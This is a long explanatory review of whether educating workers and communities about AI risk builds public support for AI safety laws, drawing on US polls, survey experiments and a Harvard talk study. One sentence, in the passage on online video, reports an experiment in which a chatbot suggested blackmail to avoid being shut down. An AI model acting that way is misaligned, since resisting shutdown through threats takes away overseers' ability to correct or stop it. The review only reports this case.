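# Does educating workers and communities about AI risk build support for AI safety policy?

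## The proposal and the steps it depends on

Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates, researchers and union leaders want specialists and organisers to teach workers and local residents about AI risk. They hope this will build public support for AI safety laws that would protect these people, and so make the laws easier to pass. AI risk means any harm that AI may cause. It includes present-day harms, such as layoffs, workplace surveillance, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and dangerous advice from chatbots, as well as existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. Most groups that have taken up the idea work in the United States, and most of the evidence comes from there too.

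When the AI Safety Awareness Foundation, which runs workshops in American cities, called for volunteers in early 2025, it wrote, "The first step in more effective AI legislation is a better informed constituency." It looked for partners among unions, churches, public libraries, schools and immigrant groups. Local people would lead the sessions and needed no knowledge of AI, because the foundation would supply slides, discussion questions and training. *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), a set of training slides for librarians from the AI Safety Awareness Project, summarizes the same theory as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice".

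### Two kinds of law

AI safety policy means rules that aim to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as required testing, incident reporting, outside audits or limits on development. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. A stronger federal version was under negotiation a year later. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government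 block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Worker protection policy governs how employers use AI. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes two examples, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed on 30 September 2026. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notice of a mass layoff caused wholly or substantially by automation. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored both bills, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them.

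A legislature can pass either kind of law without addressing the other's problem. Under SB 951, a dismissed clerk learns that software took over the job, but no developer has to test a model before releasing it. Advocates often treat the two problems as one. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organised labour, cited polling in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping existing rules for AI security. It then asked Congress for a baseline of protection with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods". The poll is weak evidence of support for worker protections, just as a union member's enthusiasm for layoff notices is weak evidence of support for testing rules.

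### From quiet persuasion to public outreach

For years the people most worried about existential risk avoided the public. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The money paid to train people who then found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

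Advocates were secretive because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems that worried them. The fear had some basis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). By about 2024, insiders were complaining about the results of this secrecy. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, the mistakes they most often saw in their community were overly theoretical argument and insularity.

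Others then called for a broader movement. In mid-2025, researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, asked why AI had not produced one. Their article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, named five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. Hollywood writers had struck over AI scripts, Google staff had protested against military work, and activists had fought facial recognition after a wrongful arrest in Detroit, but the researchers found that nobody had united these causes. Education might help with the shared grievance and the story, but it cannot supply a trigger event or a political system open to change, so on this account even very good teaching would not be enough to build a movement.

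By 2026 several groups were trying to organise the public around AI risk. David Krueger, an AI professor, founded Evitable to "inform and organize the public" and planned partnerships with existing civil society organisations. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit on extinction risk, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argued that the AI safety movement can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political campaign funds, had reported raising more than $75 million.

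Unions are an obvious candidate for such an alliance, and some have shown interest. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that a coalition of unions, faith groups, progressives and the conservative Steve Bannon announced joint principles on AI in March 2026. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has its own AI initiative, and its technology institute is listed as a supporter by the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that helped coordinate the declaration. But *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reported that unions disagree about AI. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI researchers need to hear more from workers and unions* argues that workers should teach specialists, rather than the reverse. It offers as a model a five-year agreement between the AFL-CIO and the National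 Science Foundation, a US federal agency that supports scientific research and education.

The commentator Anton Leicht rejects the popular movement altogether. He told Transformer that the causes that mobilise people, such as bans on new data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and that a movement addressing everyone's worries may drop existential risk. On this view, the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the vague support most people already give to regulation, and a clumsy campaign could ruin both. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. They disagree mainly about what ordinary people will ask for once they have learned about AI, and less about whether they can learn about it.

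### Teaching people and organising laboratories

Early discussions of unions and AI safety considered a different plan. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (which funded much early AI safety research), proposed a union of data scientists and engineers across the AI companies. Its members would be hard to replace, so they could demand slower AI development and strike if they did not get it. Readers doubted that AI workers wanted to slow down, since many hold shares in their employers and enjoy the work.

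One reader suggested looking further afield, for instance to teachers' unions, which could boycott AI products until the makers adopted safety measures. The reader thought this might not be "an impossible sell", partly because most union members and organisers were on the political left and many on the left already distrusted AI. This suggestion is close to the present proposal, but a campaign that relies on distrust of AI on one side of politics may lose support from the other.

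*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, lists obstacles to the plan to organise inside the companies. Under American labour law, employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but not over business strategy. Supervisors cannot join the union, which probably excludes anyone who leads a research team. An employer can permanently replace workers who strike for economic reasons, and many researchers depend on work visas or on shares they do not yet own. The post instead proposes a public pledge in which employees promise to resign together if their company crosses agreed red lines.

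A strike or mass resignation puts direct pressure on a company and would work even if the public had never heard of the dispute. Teaching can create pressure only by changing people's opinions. This is true of both a library workshop open to anyone and a union's course for its members, although the union can also use its lobbyists, meetings and membership list to turn those opinions into pressure.

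### Six steps from a workshop to a law

For teaching to produce a safety law, six things have to happen:

1. The teaching reaches people.
2. They understand it.
3. Their concern about AI changes.
4. They come to support a specific safety policy.
5. They care enough to act, for example by voting on the issue or calling a legislator.
6. Lawmakers respond.

The proposal fails if any step fails, and modest losses at each step add up. The AI Safety Awareness Project counted more than 50 library workshops and more than 1,000 patrons by January 2026, or about twenty people per workshop. If, for illustration, half of any 1,000 people dropped out at each step from understanding to action, about 60 would remain to contact their legislators. The real losses may be smaller because some people arrive already worried, but then less of the resulting action would be due to the workshop.

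Online video reaches far more people. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views. Views are a poor measure of understanding, though. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

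Much of the enthusiasm for teaching rests on what scholars call the information deficit model, the assumption that people fail to support a policy because they lack facts and will support it once they have them. A health agency acts on this assumption when it responds to low vaccination rates by posting leaflets about vaccine safety. Krueger, in *AI is not inevitable*, comes close to it when he writes that getting people to understand how dire the situation is would be "half the battle", the other half being to show them that they still have power. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, goes further and attributes scepticism to "a lack of understanding of what the risks are". That premise is shaky for existential risk, because informed people dispute the risk itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent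 danger to the whole species. Sherman sees a different problem, and told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference". If Sherman is right, more facts will not help much, because the obstacle is getting people to act.

Comparing people who attended an AI workshop with people who did not is not enough to show whether teaching changes concern. Union members who attend may be more worried than those who stay at home simply because worried people sign up, so the comparison shows only a correlation. In a randomised experiment, researchers might draw lots to decide which members attend. Any later difference in worry beyond what chance would produce must then come from the workshop. A survey experiment applies the same method to messages. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, for example giving half an article on AI and layoffs and the other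 half an article on gardening, and then compare their answers.

Wilson's own pilot study gives a reason to run a proper experiment, but its design limits what else it can show. One hundred Americans, including 20 of Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk and spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 81% more support for federal regulation of AI. But all four texts were alarming, so there was no control group. Immediately after reading, participants rated how their own views had changed, on a scale with three options for more concern and only one for less. Random assignment could only show whether one text worked better than another, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

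Wilson also asked about regulation in general, and general support may not carry over to a particular bill. Short and Casper (2025), in *Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, asked 300 working adults in three states about 18 proposals. Average support was 91% for labelling AI-made content but 38% for slowing AI development. People who fear AI also fear different things. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes child safety advocates, labour groups, opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction, and expresses doubt that they can form an effective coalition.

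Even firm support for a policy may have little effect if the issue has low salience, meaning that people consider it less important than other issues. A voter may favour safety tests for AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that mobilising people around everyday concerns such as jobs and children can raise the salience of AI and create "policy demand" for broader measures. Fear of superintelligence has not yet produced many large protests. A San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate.

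Lawmakers' response is the hardest step to credit to anyone. If a safety law passes after a series of workshops, the workshops may not have caused it, since officials also listen to experts, companies, donors and each other. California enacted SB 53 four months before the AI Safety Awareness Project put the audience for its library events at a little over 1,000 people nationwide, and those events seem unlikely to have had much to do with the law.

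## What workers and the public already believe about AI risk

How much support education can add depends heavily on the policy, because it can't win over people who already agree. In recent American surveys, 86% of adults backed independent safety standards for AI, while 38% backed slowing AI development. Education could therefore add at most 14 percentage points of support for the standards and 62 for slowing development.

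### Concern and general support for regulation

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% called the pace about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation.

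Most Americans also want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults from the same month, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed in all three surveys, though the majorities were larger among Democrats.

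Respondents may interpret "more regulation" differently, with one thinking of deepfakes and another of electricity bills. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, used a more specific question. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. This is better evidence of support for AI safety policy because the question described a type of rule that safety advocates want and mentioned a possible downside.

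The idea that future AI systems could threaten human survival is no longer strange to most Americans either. In the same poll, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned. But when the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some people who said they were "somewhat concerned" about extinction may also not have thought much about it before being asked.

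Americans' general worry about AI has hardly changed in three years. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, after three more years of news coverage, warnings and protests. But 71% now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

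The Annenberg researchers questioned the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. The share who said there was "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, so the change could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points. Views on AI can evidently shift within four months, even while general demand for regulation barely changes.

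### Support for particular policies

For *Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, Short and Casper surveyed 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 about 18 specific proposals. A majority backed every proposal except slowing AI development, which 38% supported. Content labels had the most support, at 91%. Across all the proposals, 75% of answers were "support" or "strong support".

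Labels on AI-generated content are no burden to readers and address a problem that many people have already met online. AI safety policy includes similarly undemanding rules, such as requirements to test models or report incidents, as well as limits on development. The testing and reporting requirements probably don't need a campaign to make them popular. Limits do need one, because a slowdown might delay a medical treatment or weaken the economy, and people would not see the disaster it prevented. Someone who supports labels or testing does not necessarily support limits.

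A sample of 300 is large enough to support that contrast. If the respondents were a random sample of working-class adults in those states, the margin of error would be about three points for the 91% figure and between five and six for the 38% figure, far less than the 53-point gap. But the sample is too small to reliably rank two proposals with 70% and 74% support, or to show that a proposal with 53% support had majority support in the population. If the three states each supplied 100 people, a result near 50% in one state would have a margin of about ten points. The 5,400 answers add little precision, because each person gave 18 of them and someone who likes one rule tends to like others.

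The three states are also not representative of the country. All of them voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and liberal respondents supported the proposals somewhat more often than conservative ones, so a similar survey of workers in Ohio or Texas might find lower support overall.

The 38% support for slowing development is surprisingly low compared with other surveys. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Change over time cannot fully explain the difference, since 71% of respondents in a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) supported regulation to slow AI down, although fewer than half said it was developing too fast.

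| Source | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | 2023 | AI development is "too fast" | 48.9% |
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | 2023 | Agree with government regulation that slows AI development | 71.0% |
| Short and Casper | March 2025 | Support slowing the overall pace of AI development | 38% |
| Labow | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast in the United States | 64% |
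| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Companies should slow down | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |

Part of the explanation may be that people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. The 2023 survey offers a check, because it included the opposite statement too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported average agreement of 4.90 on a seven-point scale with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 with "I oppose" it. People who agreed with everything would have scored high on both, so most of the support seems real, if mild. Context may also matter. Quinnipiac's pollsters gave respondents a reason for stopping, which was that nobody had yet evaluated the systems' safety.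 Short and Casper's respondents judged a slowdown alongside 17 other proposals, which may have made it look drastic by comparison.

Pollsters who add opposing arguments or rival options still find support for regulation. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults on five proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties ultimately favoured all five. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reported that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative. The group has an interest in that result, though it fits what university pollsters have found. Fathom's *AI Governance* makes the fair criticism that standard polls find easy agreement on principles such as child safety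 and accountability. Legislators also need to know what people would give up for those principles.

### Differences by income and occupation

Workers' views of AI vary with income and race. The liberal group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos found that only a third of American workers expected AI to improve their jobs, Semafor reported. Four in ten of those earning at least $100,000 expected this, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their work, and Black workers were more likely than white workers to predict that it would replace their job. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that April also found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat, while those with higher incomes saw it as a benefit.

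The largest of these surveys of working-class opinion comes from Working Families Power, a group allied with a progressive party. It contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, whom it identified by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. According to The New Republic, 73% were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62% that it could affect their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported that 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 79% supported rules making companies share the gains from AI with staff. The least popular idea, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69% support.

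Some of the wording invited agreement, such as "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". A bigger difficulty for the proposal is that the popular ideas concern training, pay and taxes, not AI safety. A teacher visiting a union hall will probably find firm opinions about layoffs. There is much less evidence on what the same audience thinks about model testing, and a good part of it comes from Short and Casper's 300 respondents.

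People who worry about their jobs do not necessarily want more regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement rose with income and education, although in the American polls poorer people expect less good from AI. Occupation made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that concern about jobs is widely shared across occupations. If so, organisers need not confine themselves to the trades most exposed to automation.

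Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary regulations. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first. This preference was weaker among an elite with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, even though this group agreed more readily that AI needs rules. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and company control.

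### Knowledge, concern and priority

A person can know little about AI, worry about it a great deal and still care more about food prices. Polls often fail to separate knowledge, worry and priority, and a course on AI risk might change one without changing the others.

Most people have heard of AI, but few know how it works. In the Annenberg survey, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the knowledge of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in a preregistered study in late 2024, and rewarded correct answers. They asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules or by a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Only 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have produced about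 33%, so many people apparently had a mistaken idea of how these models work.

Most people lacked this basic fact but still worried and wanted action. In the group that had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. These results do not fit the information deficit model, under which people who lack the facts would see no need for a policy.

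Their demands were mostly economic. When asked why politicians should act, many mentioned job losses, while others mentioned regulation or a general dislike of AI. Battiston and colleagues also asked people to pick a preferred policy from nine options, including robot taxes, stronger regulation of large technology companies, breaking those companies up, minimum wages, a universal income and education. Safety tests for powerful models were not an option. The 64% is therefore evidence of demand for help with automation, but only weak evidence of support for AI safety policy.

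Battiston and colleagues offered respondents three petitions, one favourable to AI and automation, one critical and one balanced. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did so through a link at the end of the survey. The researchers note that 3% of the American population would still mean 6.8 million signatures, but few campaigners can show every citizen a link just after a long questionnaire on the subject. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the critical one, so even the people who signed were not mainly asking for restrictions.

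Part of the reason may be that AI competes with other problems. When Navigator asked Americans in December 2025 to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue on the list grew as much that year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. It was still a much lower priority than living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) or healthcare (41%). Because people could pick five issues, AI was presumably only the fourth or fifth priority for some of the 21%, and the share who would base their vote on it must be smaller.

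Americans have therefore moved AI up their list of priorities much faster than they have grown worried about it. Pew's measure of worry was the same in 2026 as in 2023, while the share of Americans who ranked AI among their top five issues tripled in ten months. Likely causes of that rise are the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the Quinnipiac poll, the calls for a slowdown from leaders of AI companies, and the midterm campaign, in which data centres became an issue. Library workshops cannot have caused it, because they had only about a thousand participants. If news and elections raised AI's rank, it may fall again when coverage declines and the campaign ends. Teaching might then help keep people interested, although these polls don't test that.

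Some people are worried about AI but do nothing because they think there is nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was people losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock and also mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

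### Do informed or worried people want more regulation?

On average, people who see more risk in AI want stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues analysed the answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They compared this measure with support for slowing AI development and for a set of bans, such as a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.

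Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans, which is high for survey data (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, politics, trust and other differences. After that adjustment, someone one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was about half a standard deviation higher in support for a slowdown. A standard deviation measures how widely answers typically vary.

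Worry matters less for milder policies. In an August 2026 message test, Engagious (2026) found that people supported six measures, including federal safety tests, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Support for regulation in general was partly tied to people's expectations of AI. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it tested, so raising alarm may be unnecessary for winning support for testing, and more useful for policies such as a slowdown or a ban.

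The evidence on whether people who know more about AI are more supportive of regulation is less consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that they were, as were people who saw AI as a high risk. But Bullock and colleagues found that people who used AI or followed news about it more were slightly less supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.21). In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Being used to a technology is different from knowing about it, and often goes with trusting it. A class that mainly shows workers how to use a chatbot might conceivably make them less worried about AI.

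None of these correlations shows that teaching causes support. Suppose an electrician reads about technology every evening, knows a lot about AI and favours strict rules. The reading may have produced the opinion, or a distrust of large companies may have led to both. People who already want to ban a technology also have a reason to rate its dangers highly. Bullock and colleagues asked respondents about risk and policy in one sitting, mostly on the same scale, so a habit of agreeing with statements could inflate the link, although a statistical check suggested that this was not a major problem.

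Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers have measured, and the result can depend on which ones they include. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05). After the researchers adjusted for trust in companies and in AI, people who trusted government more were clearly more supportive. If they had measured and included another factor, the results for risk or knowledge might also have changed. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of hypothetical regulations, but they did not randomly assign anyone to learn about AI.

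A single workshop might increase support for an AI slowdown only slightly, even if the whole adjusted link between perceived risk and support is causal. In that case, if the workshop raised participants' perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation, their support would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points on Bullock and colleagues' seven-point scale.

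## What changes when people are taught about AI risk

Researchers have run several experiments on teaching people about AI, but most used a short text rather than a class and surveyed people minutes later. They found that a single session can make people more worried about AI. The effects on support for particular policies were less consistent, and there is very little evidence on how long any of these effects last.

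### A talk at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of a public class was an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, which had no comparison group. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. He presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

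*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that audience members completed both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints of the ranges.

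About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. If those who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but only because the answer ranges were wide and the middle answer moved up one range.

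Survey respondents also reported how much they had heard about the subject before that day. The last column below shows how much each group contributed to the overall change, calculated as the group's average change times its size, divided by 89.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) | Added to overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
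| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 | +2.0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 | +3.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 | +1.1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −0.4 |

These contributions add up to about six points. The 89th person had heard nothing about the subject and also gave a higher estimate afterwards.

People who knew a little moved the most on average (+12), but those with moderate familiarity (+10) accounted for more than half of the overall change because there were twice as many of them. With groups this small, the difference between the two averages could easily be chance. The gap between these two groups and the people who had already heard a great deal is more convincing.

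The obvious explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already made up their minds. All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers did not simply have more room to change theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the pattern, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known very little before.

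If people new to the subject do change their views the most, a library or union hall might be a better place to teach than Harvard, where 47% of the matched audience had heard a great deal about the subject or called themselves experts. But the Harvard audience was also unusually receptive. They had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at about 50% before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%, although their question, unlike Harvard's, did not ask them to assume that companies would continue unimpeded. Skeptics probably stayed away from the talk. A voluntary workshop would attract a similarly willing audience, but a session at a regular union meeting would also reach members who came for other reasons.

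The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, since hardly any outside news could have reached the audience in an hour. But it leaves open whether the arguments changed people's beliefs or only their answers, because some people may give the answer the speaker seems to want, even in an anonymous survey. A second audience that heard a talk on an unrelated book would show how much answers change when people are simply asked the same questions twice. Forty people also completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the average change is too high.

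Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study of the talk's effect, and Kestin hosted the conversation, so both had reason to hope the event would work. To their credit, they published the experts' results and discussed the self-selection and social pressure, but an independent team should repeat the study before anyone relies on its numbers.

The survey also provides little evidence about support for policy. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Someone can agree with that statement without supporting mandatory tests, a slowdown or any other rule. The Harvard study is mainly evidence about a change in concern, which is the third of the six steps from a workshop to a law.

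### Articles and headlines

Written warnings also change people's views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 718 Americans read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a system "thinks". The wording made little difference. To check that one reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's likely power with that of nuclear weapons. The warnings had a substantial effect on readers' views, measured with questions about such topics as losing control of AI, the replacement of human workers and AI's overall effect on society.

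The experiment also provides some evidence that people can understand such material. Readers took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers kept only those who answered at least seven of nine questions correctly. Of the 100 people who received the warnings, 97 passed. They were paid volunteers whose main language was English, and they took the test immediately, so the result shows that ordinary adults can follow an article about catastrophic risk when they have a reason to concentrate. Workers tired from a shift might do worse.

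Reading headlines about AI risk can slightly raise people's sense of how dangerous AI is. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction, while a control group read none. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

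Hoes and Gilardi mainly examined the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. They found no consistent sign of this. In most comparisons, people who read the extinction headlines remained at least as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, and they still thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe. A teacher can therefore probably mention existential risk to workers without making them care less about layoffs.

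Giving people more detail about AI risks does not necessarily make them more worried. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that the website Clearer Thinking ran with 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4. About half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among people who saw the longer descriptions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

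Travis M. concludes that giving people more information about these dangers is unlikely to change their minds much. That is a fair warning to anyone who relies on the information deficit model, but the claim is somewhat broader than the experiment can support. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Everyone also read a list of 16 dangers, so it compared people who had a little information with people who had more. Some of the longer descriptions were not especially frightening either. The one on biased algorithms pointed out that humans are often biased too, and that their biases may be harder to detect.

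The results are compatible if people react mostly to the first mention of a danger and less to the details. In that case, a teacher with an hour might do better to spend ten minutes on the risks and the rest on what the audience could do about them. No experiment has yet compared such a lesson with one that is mostly about the risks.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

One experiment did measure support for policies after people read about catastrophic AI risk. A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results online under the name Johanna, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because they escaped human control. One version covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third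 began with fear and moved on to hope. The control group read none of the articles.

This is an early result. The post has no date, but the questions use wording from 2023 polls, and Johanna knew of almost no earlier research on how such articles affect opinion. The public has since heard far more about AI, so the same articles might have less effect now.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

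Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether people would support a US federal agency that regulates AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group, so people can come to favour a regulator without reading the most alarming version. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear, because the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

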